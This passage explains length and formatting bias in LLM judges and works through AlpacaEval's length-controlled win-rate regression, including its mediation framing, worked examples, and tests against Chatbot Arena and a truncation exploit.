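Ties also complicate the comparison. People called ties in 94.6% of the safety comparisons and 72.4% of the truthfulness comparisons, while most judges called far fewer. Since a tie counts as half a vote for each answer, calling more ties pulls the share for the longer answer towards 50%. Suppose people call 90 of 100 pairs ties and pick the longer answer in seven of the other ten, which gives the longer answer a share of 52%. A judge that calls 50 ties and picks the longer answer in 35 of the other 50 gives it a share of 60%. The judge then has an excess preference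 of eight points, even though both pick the longer answer in 70% of the pairs they don't call ties.

The figures for overall quality are therefore more trustworthy, because people called only 13.8% of those comparisons ties. They are also the closest to the AlpacaEval judge's task. In English, the average excess over people for overall quality was 6.7 points, somewhat more than the first AlpacaEval judge's four points.

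Mikhailov and colleagues also looked at pairs that people had called ties but the judge had not. The judges picked the longer answer in 68.7% of these cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This suggests that length influences judges in close calls, but the figure overstates how often it does so because it leaves out pairs that the judge also called ties. Only one person labeled each pair, though a second reviewed the labels, so some of the "ties" may be pairs on which another annotator would have chosen the longer answer.

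### Longer answers in medical rankings

Longer answers also ranked much higher in a study of more recent judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians and then rank all the answers to each question from best to worst. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more on a scale from 0 to 5. The study mainly tested whether judges prefer their own answers, and it found a preference of 1.22 places, slightly less than the difference associated with doubling the length.

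The association was stronger in simulated consultations, where each model played a doctor and another model played the patient. Doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places when the judges saw two turns of the conversation, and 2.7 to 3.0 places when they saw four or more. With eight candidates, the largest possible move is seven places.

These estimates compare answers to the same question, ranked by the same judge, and adjust for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. Adjusting for the model accounts for the possibility that stronger models write longer answers. But a single model may also write more when it has more relevant information to give, and a longer consultation may include more of the questions a doctor should ask. The study therefore measures a partly adjusted preference for longer answers and can't show how much of it is bias.

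The judging criteria included completeness and verifiability, both of which can reward extra text, but they probably don't explain the whole effect. Ansari and colleagues also asked the judges to rank the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, and the two methods agreed on which answer was better for 91.5% of pairs. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it isn't known yet whether doctors would also prefer the longer answers.

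Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long clinical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. This is much stronger evidence of bias, because thoroughness can't justify a high score for an answer to a different question.

### Why the results disagree

Differences between judges can't be the whole explanation, because three judges appear in the padding test, the comparison with people and the correlation study.

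| Judge | Length score on padded pairs | Excess over people, in points | Correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +9.9 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 | 0.0025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 | 0.0035 |

The columns use different units, so only the order of the judges can be compared across them. Llama 3.3 70B ranks as the most biased on the first two measures and has the lowest correlation on the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro favours padded answers much more than Claude does but is closer to human judgements on ordinary answers.

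One likely reason is that the extra text in the padding test contains almost nothing of value, while in ordinary answers it often contains something useful. Claude may ignore filler but value real detail more than the annotators did. The prompts also differ, since Mikhailov and colleagues asked for verdicts on five criteria at once, and more demanding prompts had already moved Claude towards preferring longer answers in *Judging the Judges*. With only 50 padded pairs, chance may account for some of the difference too.

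The excess also depends on the question the judge has to answer. In *PRIMEAPE* it averaged 6.5 points for naturalness but only 1.4 for relevance. In Hindi it was −2.8 points. The judges favoured length almost as strongly there as elsewhere, but the annotators favoured it more, choosing the longer answer 77% of the time. Leaving out the three least reliable judges raises the Hindi figure to +0.4.

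Better judges seem to have a smaller excess preference for longer answers. Among the nine judges in *PRIMEAPE* that usually gave usable verdicts, the three that best matched people's choices (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B) also had the smallest excess preferences. This is partly unavoidable, because a judge that always agreed with people would have no excess. In the medical study, more recent models still ranked longer answers higher, though some of those answers may have deserved it.

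Most of this evidence comes from short texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculated that answers average 194 tokens in MT-Bench and 195 in RewardBench, while the research reports, surveys and stories in their own benchmark average about 9,250. They found that judges' agreement with experts on these longer texts varied widely between tasks. A preference for length measured on 200-token answers may be weaker, stronger or absent when both texts are thousands of tokens long.

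None of the 2025 and 2026 studies in this section tested GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0. The most direct evidence on it comes from Hu and colleagues' experiments, in which it rated answers lower when their text was repeated three times and rated more detailed answers higher.

### Length compared with formatting

Formatting can sway a judge more than length does. In another 50 pairs from *Judging the Judges*, both answers have the same content, but one uses markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other is in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The score is again a difference in shares of wins, here markdown's share minus plain prose's.

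Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 for formatting, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. The contrast between formatting and length is sharpest for Claude, which strongly preferred markdown but did not favour padded text. The paper concludes that formatting has a much larger effect than length for every judge, but in its own figures Llama's length score of +0.44 is slightly higher than its formatting score.

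A good judge should score zero or below on the length test, but some preference for markdown may be reasonable if it makes answers easier to read. The results by subject are consistent with that explanation. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time for mathematics, where it can separate the steps of a solution. In creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose.

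If longer answers tend to have more headings and lists, some of the judges' apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons is a preference for formatting. Correcting a win rate for length would also remove part of that formatting preference, but a well-formatted answer would still have an advantage over a plain one of the same length.

To test whether people also prefer markdown, the paper's author and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the formatting made little consistent difference to them, though two people are a very small sample.

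## How the length-controlled win rate is computed

AlpacaEval corrects for length by running a regression on preferences the judge has already given, rather than trying to stop the judge from favouring longer answers. Dubois and colleagues began by asking what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

AlpacaEval only predicts how the judge would compare answers of equal length, whereas Hu and colleagues' AdapAlpaca has the judge compare answers of roughly the same length. AlpacaEval's correction therefore needs no new calls to the judge. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms gives a command that recalculates a model's scores from its existing judgments.

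### The causal question

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives diet as an example, because socioeconomic status affects what people eat, which in turn affects their risk of heart disease. The part of the effect that runs through diet is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

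In AlpacaEval, the cause is which model wrote the answer, the outcome is the judge's preference, and the mediator is the answer's length. A model may win because its answers are more accurate (a direct effect) or because they are longer (an indirect effect).

Length is a mediator, because the model affects how long its answers are and length affects the judge's preference. It is often called a confounder, but a confounder is a common cause of both the exposure and the outcome, as age is for Alzheimer's disease and death. An analysis that ignores a confounder gets the size of the effect wrong. The raw win rate ignores a mediator, so it still correctly measures how strongly the judge prefers a model's answers, length included. The length-controlled win rate estimates what that preference would be if the answers being compared were equally long.

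That question concerns the controlled direct effect, the effect of a cause when the mediator has the same fixed value d for everyone:

CDE(d) = E[Y_1d] − E[Y_0d]

Y_1d is the outcome with the cause present and the mediator at d, and Y_0d is the outcome with the cause absent and the mediator at d. In AlpacaEval, d is a length difference of zero. Y_1d is then the judge's preference for the evaluated model's answer, and Y_0d is its preference for the baseline's answer over an identical one, which is always 0.5. So the controlled direct effect is the length-controlled win rate minus 50 points. For example, a length-controlled win rate of 31% means a direct effect of −19 points.

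Schuler and colleagues illustrate the controlled direct effect with a campaign to prevent burns in children, which works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. If the city then caps all water heaters at 120°F, the controlled direct effect is the effect the campaign still has under the cap. They think this effect is of interest only when someone expects an outside change to fix the mediator, which here is the water heater setting. Nobody forces AI models to write answers of equal length, so AlpacaEval uses the idea more loosely, as a standard of comparison.

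They also point out that a "controlled indirect effect" doesn't exist, so subtracting the length-controlled win rate from the raw one doesn't, in general, give the effect of length.

To estimate a controlled direct effect, researchers must assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the cause and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome, according to *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies. The first assumption is easy to defend here because every model answers the same 805 instructions. The second is doubtful because a model that understands a question well may write a longer and better answer.

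### The regression

Dubois and colleagues model the judge's preference on each instruction as the sum of three terms on the log-odds scale:

P(m wins on x) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( Δlen / sd(Δlen) ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_m, θ_b | Overall strength of the evaluated model m and the baseline b |
| Δlen | Length of m's answer to instruction x minus the length of b's |
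| sd(Δlen) | Standard deviation of that difference over all the instructions |
| φ | How much the preference depends on length, for this pair of models |
| γ_x | How difficult instruction x is for the baseline |
| ψ_m, ψ_b | How strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty |

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the part of the result that length and the choice of instruction don't explain. It includes any difference in ability, but also any advantage from formatting or from the judge's preference for answers like its own. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same regression to score models that tailor their answers to a user, is therefore too generous in describing the term as the inherent difference in ability.

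*The length term.* Dividing by the standard deviation makes length differences comparable across models whose lengths vary by different amounts. If the standard deviation is 800 characters, an answer that is 800 characters longer than the baseline's gets a value of +1. The formula does not subtract the average difference first, as many kinds of standardization do, so zero still means equal length. The correction depends on this because it sets the term to zero.

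The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, then maps the result to between −1 and 1. It turns 0.5 into 0.46, 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76, and the second adds only 0.20. Tanh also caps the influence of length at φ in either direction. With φ = 1, extra length can raise a win rate from 50% to at most 73%.

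A single tanh term levels off but never turns down, so it can't reproduce the result of Hu and colleagues' experiment, in which very long answers did slightly worse than long ones.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to human votes from Chatbot Arena, but divided the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths. Before a final rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. AlpacaEval's formula treats both differences as 20 tokens. The proportional measure seems more sensible for a test set that mixes quick factual questions with requests for essays.

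Another difference between the two regressions is that LMSYS estimated one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one, φ, for each. A separate φ makes sense if one model fills its longer answers with facts and another with padding, because the judge may react differently to each. But if the judge rewards facts more than padding, the informative model gets the larger φ, and AlpacaEval then takes more credit away from it for the same extra length.

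*The instruction term.* A high γ_x means other models tend to do relatively well against the baseline on instruction x. The baseline's ψ can be set to zero, as explained below. A model with ψ_m = 1 then follows the usual pattern of easy and hard instructions, and a model with ψ_m = 0 is equally likely to win on every instruction, apart from the effect of length.

γ_x is not another mediator, because the evaluated model doesn't affect how hard an instruction is. Dubois and colleagues include it because it accounts for some of the variation in the judge's preferences, which makes the other estimates more precise. It can also prevent errors in the estimate of φ. Suppose the baseline is unusually good at coding, and the evaluated model writes its longest answers to coding questions. Those long answers will often lose. Without γ_x, the estimate of φ would be too low, because the losses would look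 like a penalty for length.

### Fitting the regression

The calculation has four steps.

1. Fit one joint regression to the preferences for every model on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. Save the 805 values of γ_x and discard the rest.
2. For each model separately, estimate θ_m, φ and ψ_m from its own 805 preferences, using the saved values of γ_x.
3. Set the length term to zero and calculate the model's predicted chance of winning on each instruction.
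4. Average the 805 predictions.

As a formula, steps 3 and 4 are

LC winrate(m, b) = 100 × E_x[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

The judge's actual preferences affect the result of this formula only through the estimated coefficients. If the judge makes a surprising choice on one instruction, that choice counts directly in the raw win rate but affects the length-controlled win rate only through its small influence on the fit.

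Step 1 has to use many models at once because a single model provides only one preference per instruction, which is far too little to estimate how hard each instruction is. Fixing ψ_m − ψ_b at 1 sets the scale of γ_x. Otherwise, doubling every γ_x and halving every ψ would give the same predictions.

The baseline is the same for every model on the leaderboard, so Dubois and colleagues set θ_b and ψ_b to zero. That leaves three coefficients per model and one per instruction. With 128 models, the regression estimates 1,189 coefficients from 103,040 preferences, which is plenty of data.

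"Fitting" here means choosing the coefficients that minimize the cross-entropy between the predictions and the judge's preferences. For a preference f and a prediction q, this is

loss = −[ f · ln q + (1 − f) · ln(1 − q) ]

In AlpacaEval 2.0, f is usually a fraction. The loss is smallest when q equals f. The judge's preference for the short answer in the egg example was 0.35, so a prediction of 0.35 has a loss of 0.65, and a prediction of 0.80 has a loss of 1.12.

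Dubois and colleagues add an L2 penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the square of each coefficient, which discourages extreme values. They combine it with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, fits the regression on four and checks its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for checking. Cross-validation is usually used to choose a penalty that stops the regression from fitting noise. The precaution matters little with this much data, but it helps anyone who applies the method to a few models or a small set of instructions.

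Because step 2 fits each model separately, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier scores. Each score depends only on the preference data for that model and the saved γ_x. A joint fit would give slightly different values of γ_x each time a model was added, and every score would shift a little. However, the saved values reflect which instructions were hard for the baseline relative to the models of early 2024. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that refitting would improve the estimates, but they didn't think the improvement was worth constantly updating the leaderboard.

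### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model has a model term of −0.8 and φ = 1, and the instruction has γ_x = 0, so the instruction term is zero. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. The log-odds are then −0.8 + 0.76 = −0.04, which gives the model a 49% chance of winning. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.8 and the chance falls to 31%. The model nearly matches the baseline only because its answer is longer.

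Now suppose another model has the same coefficients but writes an answer one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's.

| | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Length term | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| Log-odds | −0.04 | −1.56 |
| Predicted preference | 49% | 17% |
| Length-controlled preference | 31% | 31% |

The two models end up with the same length-controlled win rate. Removing the length term moves the log-odds by 0.76 for both, but the wordy model's win rate falls by 18 percentage points while the terse one's rises by only 14, because the same change in log-odds changes the win rate more near 50%. Corrections on the real leaderboard can be about this large. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were on average about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

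Computing a real score also requires the instruction term and the final average. Here is the calculation for the wordy model on three instructions, with ψ_m − ψ_b = 1.

| γ_x | Standardized length difference | Prediction with length | Prediction at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 | 66% | 55% |
| 0 | +1 | 49% | 31% |
| −1 | +2 | 30% | 14% |
| Average | | 48% | 33% |

The model's length-controlled win rate on these three instructions is 33%. AlpacaEval converts each instruction's log-odds to a probability, then averages the probabilities. Averaging the log-odds first would give −0.8, or 31%, which isn't the model's expected share of wins.

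### Why the result still behaves like a win rate

Length control keeps the raw win rate's symmetry and its score of 50% for a model against itself. To see why, write s_x for the log-odds at equal length:

s_x = (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

When a model is compared with itself, θ_m = θ_b and ψ_m = ψ_b, so s_x is zero on every instruction. The logistic of zero is 0.5, so the average is 50%.

When the two models swap places, both differences change sign and s_x becomes −s_x. Since logistic(−s) = 1 − logistic(s), every prediction p becomes 1 − p, and a score of w% becomes (100 − w)%.

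The full regression has these properties too. Swapping the models reverses the length difference, and tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so the length term also changes sign as long as φ is the same in both directions.

Simpler corrections can break these rules. Suppose a model wins 40% of the time with answers twice as long as the baseline's. If a benchmark divides each win rate by the ratio of that system's answer length to its opponent's, the model's score falls to 20%. But the baseline wins 60% of the time with answers half as long, so its score rises to 120%.

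Developers can extend the regression to other biases without losing these properties, as long as each added term changes sign when the models swap places and is zero when the answers don't differ on the feature it measures. LMSYS added three such terms, for the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Length still had the largest coefficient in its analysis of human votes, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031.

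The regression can also predict how any two models on the leaderboard would do against each other. Suppose model A has θ = −0.8, model B has θ = −1.8, and their ψ values are equal. On an instruction with γ_x = 0, their length-controlled scores against the baseline are 31% and 14%. Against each other, the log-odds are −0.8 − (−1.8) = 1, so A should beat B 73% of the time. This calculation doesn't need φ, because the length term is zero. The judge has never compared A with B, so the prediction holds only if the judge's preferences are additive on the log-odds scale.

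### The penalty on φ

A model's short answers may lose because they are short or because they lack useful content. For example, a model might write good, full answers to everyday questions but reply to every coding request with one useless sentence. Its losses would coincide with its short answers, and a regression could fit this pattern with a large φ. The length-controlled score would then be computed as if the coding failures were mostly due to length.

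A developer could create the same pattern on purpose by truncating every answer to a few characters except those that are clearly good and about as long as the baseline's. Suppose that out of 100 instructions, the ten full answers win 80% of the time and the 90 truncated ones win 2% of the time. The raw win rate is 9.8%. The truncated answers have a length feature close to −1, so the closest fit has θ_m of about 1.4 and φ of about 5.3. Setting the length term to zero then gives a length-controlled win rate of 80%, as if the 90 truncated answers would have been as good as the other ten at full length.

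To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues put an additional weak penalty on φ. A large φ adds to the loss, so the fit attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain what remains. If a penalty held φ to 1 in the invented example, θ_m would have to drop to about −1.4 to match the raw win rate, and the length-controlled win rate would be 20% instead of 80%.

When they tried the trick on real GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the penalty removed about 60% of the unearned gain. They report that the penalty had no perceptible effect on models that weren't trying to exploit the metric. AlpacaEval is open to this trick partly because every model has its own coefficient φ. LMSYS's regression uses one coefficient for all models, so a single developer's truncated answers would barely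 change it.

In some regressions, a penalty guards against manipulation and also determines the estimate of the judge's preference. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a model in which every answer i has its own quality θ_i, and one coefficient c measures the judge's preference for a feature x_i, such as wordiness. The judge's choices depend only on the sums θ_i + c · x_i. You can subtract any number δ from c, add δ · x_i to every θ_i, and get the same predictions, so no amount of data can show how much of a wordy answer's success comes from its quality. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real judgments. Changing c and refitting the quality terms never made the fit worse, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The value of c came entirely from the penalties, which in effect assume that quality and wordiness are unrelated.

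AlpacaEval differs because each model has one θ_m for all 805 answers. Their lengths vary, so the judge's preferences contain information about φ. But this assumes that, apart from length, a model's quality relative to the baseline varies between instructions only in line with γ_x. If a model's longer answers are also better for some other reason, φ absorbs part of that quality, and the correction removes it.

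Xu and colleagues solved the problem in their own setting by presenting the same content in a terse and a wordy version. Both versions have the same quality term, so comparing them shows the effect of wordiness directly. AlpacaEval has no such pairs, so its estimate of φ relies on the differences in length that the models happen to produce.

That variation can be too small. Suppose a model's answers are always about 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 250. The standardized difference is then around 4, and tanh maps nearly all the values to between 0.96 and 1. The length term is almost the same for every answer, so it is nearly impossible to separate from the model term. Because of the extra penalty on φ, most of the advantage of length will end up in θ_m, and the correction won't remove it. If the standard deviation were 1,000 characters, the feature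 would vary much more, and φ would be easier to estimate. The regression therefore corrects best for models whose answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's, and it can miss much of the length advantage of a model whose answers are always longer by about the same large amount.

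## Whether length control does its job

Dubois and colleagues tested the length-controlled win rate in three ways. They prompted models for longer or shorter answers and measured how much the models' scores changed, compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, and tried to inflate a score by truncating answers. Length control improved on the raw win rate in the first two tests, though it worked much better for some models than for others. In the third test, truncating answers could still raise a score.

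### Telling a model to be brief or wordy

To measure length gameability, Dubois and colleagues had six models answer AlpacaEval's instructions under three prompts: the ordinary one, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking the model to be as concise as it could while still giving the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so its ordinary answers score 50%. The last two columns give the gap between the concise and detailed scores in log-odds.

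| Model | Raw, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed | Raw distance | Length-controlled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.72 | 0.01 |
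| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Measured in log-odds, length control removed nearly four-fifths of the movement in GPT-4 Turbo's score and almost all of it in Mixtral's. It removed about 40% for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alpaca's score moved slightly more after the correction than before. The results for the weaker models look even worse in percentage points, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's range growing from 5.4 points to 6.2. This is partly because the correction raised the model's scores, and the same change in log-odds corresponds to more percentage points nearer 50%.

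Dubois and colleagues summarize the test with the standard deviation of a model's three scores, normalized so that strong and weak models are comparable. With length control, it fell from about 25% to 10%. They also fairly describe the rankings as generally stable, but a developer could still raise a model's score somewhat by adding one sentence to the prompt. Claude 2.1's ordinary answers had a length-controlled win rate of 25.3%, against 30.2% for GPT-4's. When told to give as much detail as possible, Claude reached 30.3%, about the same as GPT-4. On the raw win rate, the same instruction had put Claude well ahead, at 24.4% against 15.8%.

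Even a perfect correction could leave these scores different, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful, and the judge should then mark it down. GPT-4 Turbo's results fit this explanation. After length control, it lost eight points from brevity and gained less than two from extra detail. Claude gained five points from extra detail, which could mean that its detailed answers were better or that the regression underestimated the effect of length.

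### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Scores that resist changes in length are not much use if they rank models badly. Dubois and colleagues therefore compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. They used the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and n is the number of models. The correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. With 38 models, these correspond to a typical disagreement (the root mean square of d) of 3.8 places before the correction and 2.2 after it.

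Length control probably improved the ranking, but 38 models are too few to rule out luck. A bootstrap test, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between the two correlations, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the comparison with MT-Bench, which had 34 models in common with the Arena, was 0.06.

The changes for individual models are easier to judge. GPT-4 (June 2023) wrote answers averaging 1,140 characters, against the baseline's 2,049. Length control raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, above Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Length control lowered the Snorkel model's win rate to 30.0% and raised Claude's to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues think such changes fit the suspicion that developers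 of open models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

### Truncated answers and two simpler corrections

The correction worked less well against the truncation trick described in the previous section. Even with the extra penalty on φ, truncating all but the good answers raised a score from 3.7% to 12.2%.

Dubois and colleagues ran all three tests on two simpler corrections that AlpacaEval users had proposed. The length-balanced win rate splits a model's answers into those longer than the baseline's and those shorter, then averages the two groups' win rates:

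LB winrate = ½ · (win rate when longer) + ½ · (win rate when shorter)

The length-balanced win rate keeps the scale of an ordinary win rate, but answers longer than the baseline's and answers shorter than the baseline's each count for half of the score, however few there are in either group. If only 20 of a model's 805 answers are shorter, changing one verdict among those 20 moves the score by 2.5 points.

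Truncating answers exploits this. In the earlier invented example, ten full answers win 80% of the time and 90 truncated ones win 2%. If the ten full answers are all slightly longer than the baseline's, the length-balanced win rate is 41%, although the model wins fewer than 10% of all comparisons.

The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several such formulas, including plain division by length, and reported the one that did best. This formula uses only the average difference, so a model that is always a little wordy gets the same correction as one that is sometimes extremely wordy if their averages match.

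| Test | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Length gameability | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by truncation | 0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The regression beats the length-balanced win rate on every test. Its advantage over the length-normalized win rate is less clear, since that metric was more robust to truncation and the 0.02 difference in correlation could easily be chance. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression partly because readers can interpret the result as a win rate. It is also harder to game, which is the best empirical reason to prefer it.

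### Arena voters favour length too

Agreement with Chatbot Arena is an odd test of a correction meant to remove a preference for length, because the people who vote there also prefer longer answers. LMSYS, which ran the site, measured that preference with the regression on human votes described in the previous section. It calls the method "style control" because it adjusts each model's rating for length and markdown formatting.

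Length was the dominant style factor. If the rescaled features are in standard deviations, its coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the votes when the two models are equally strong. The effect on a single vote is modest, but controlling for style changed the ranking a good deal. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

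Length explains only part of those changes. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, and controlling for markdown alone moved it up eight. The effects of length and markdown are also hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

People on other sites vote in a similar way. SEAL Showdown is a leaderboard that asks users of a chat application to choose between two answers. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures aren't adjusted for which models wrote the longer answers.

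Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with an Arena ranking from before LMSYS introduced style control, so the ranking still reflected voters' preference for length. Controlling for length in the judge's scores made the two rankings agree more. If the judge and the voters had rewarded length equally, it should have made them agree less. This suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than the voters did, at least for these 38 models.

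Comparing length-controlled win rates with the style-controlled Arena ranking would better test whether the correction removed the right amount, since both would then be adjusted for length. The comparison still wouldn't reveal an error common to both regressions, which would wrongly discount a model whose longer answers really are better.

### Long answers to particular kinds of question

AlpacaEval estimates φ by comparing a model's longer answers to some instructions with its shorter answers to others. If the model is better at instructions that call for long answers, the regression can wrongly attribute that skill to length.

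Suppose length has no effect on the judge's choices. A model wins 60% of its comparisons on essays and 30% on factual questions, and the test has equal numbers of each, so its raw win rate is 45%. An ideal correction would leave that figure unchanged. The regression's result depends on how long the answers are, measured here in standard deviations from the baseline's length.

| Essays | Factual answers | Fitted φ | Length-controlled win rate |
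|---|---|---|---|
| 1 longer | 1 shorter | 0.82 | 44% |
| 2 longer | Equal | 1.30 | 30% |

φ should be zero in both cases, but the regression estimates a large effect of length. The error does almost no harm in the first row, where the model's answers are shorter than the baseline's as often as they are longer. In the second row, where the model's answers are never shorter, the regression uses the model's weak performance on factual questions to predict all of its equal-length results. This wrongly lowers the model's score by 15 points.

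This calculation leaves out the penalty on φ, which would shrink the error, and the instruction term γ_x. The instruction term helps if most models do better against the baseline on essays than on factual questions, because γ_x then accounts for the difference. It helps much less with strengths specific to one model.

A result from SEAL Showdown shows how misleading a coefficient of this kind can be. Scale AI included loading time in its regression and found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even though waiting doesn't improve an answer. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but allows that some unmeasured factor may explain the result. The length coefficient could also reflect an unmeasured factor.

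The remedy is to vary length while holding the model and the instruction fixed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomized trials. AlpacaEval's closest equivalent is the gameability test, where each model answered the same instructions at three lengths. If φ captured the whole effect of length and the extra words added nothing of value, a model's three length-controlled scores would match. Mixtral's scores match to within a point, but Claude 2.1's differ by 12 points, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong for Claude 2.1.

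### When almost no answers are of equal length

Some models write longer answers than the baseline on nearly every instruction. For these models, the length-controlled win rate estimates how they would do at equal length, which hardly ever occurs in the data, so the result depends on the curve that the regression assumes. The previous section showed that φ is hard to estimate for such models. Even a regression that fits the observed answers well may be wrong about answers of equal length.

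Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's in half of the comparisons and three standard deviations longer in the other half. It wins 49% of the first group and 55% of the second. AlpacaEval's tanh curve, with a model term of −0.8 and φ = 1, and a straight line on the log-odds scale both fit these results exactly. But at equal length, the tanh curve gives a win rate of 31%, while the straight line gives 46%. The data don't favour either curve, so choosing tanh, though sensible, lowers the estimate by 15 points.

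Few models on the leaderboard were in this position, because the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, itself writes long answers. In March 2024, only three of the other 14 models in the top 15 wrote longer answers than the baseline on average, and most wrote shorter ones. GPT-4 (June 2023) wrote answers little more than half as long as the baseline's, so its length-controlled score estimates how it would do if it wrote nearly twice as much. That estimate is more reliable if many of the model's answers were close to the baseline's length, which can be true even when its average is much shorter. A leaderboard could publish the share of such answers for each model. Hu and colleagues' AdapAlpaca avoids the problem by having the judge compare answers of similar length.

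### Removing credit for useful detail

Even a perfect estimate of φ would not settle whether the judge was wrong to reward length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. A regression that accounts only for an answer's length will attribute some of that benefit to wordiness and remove it from the score. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the reader wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

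The usual reply is that the correction removes only what length predicts, so a model that is more accurate than another at the same answer length keeps its whole advantage. A model whose advantage comes from saying more can still lose some of it.

A reader can deal with this by looking at both scores. If the regression measures the reward for length accurately, and the model deserved some of that reward, a fair score lies between the raw and the length-controlled win rates. That range is 30.0% to 34.9% for Snorkel's model, but 15.8% to 30.2% for GPT-4 (June 2023). How good GPT-4 looks therefore depends heavily on whether its short answers were efficient or incomplete, which neither score measures.

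### Choosing the best length

The gameability test compared only three prompts, but a developer could search for the length that scores best. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, trained a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, then ran AlpacaEval with progressively tighter limits. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At its best length, the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium.

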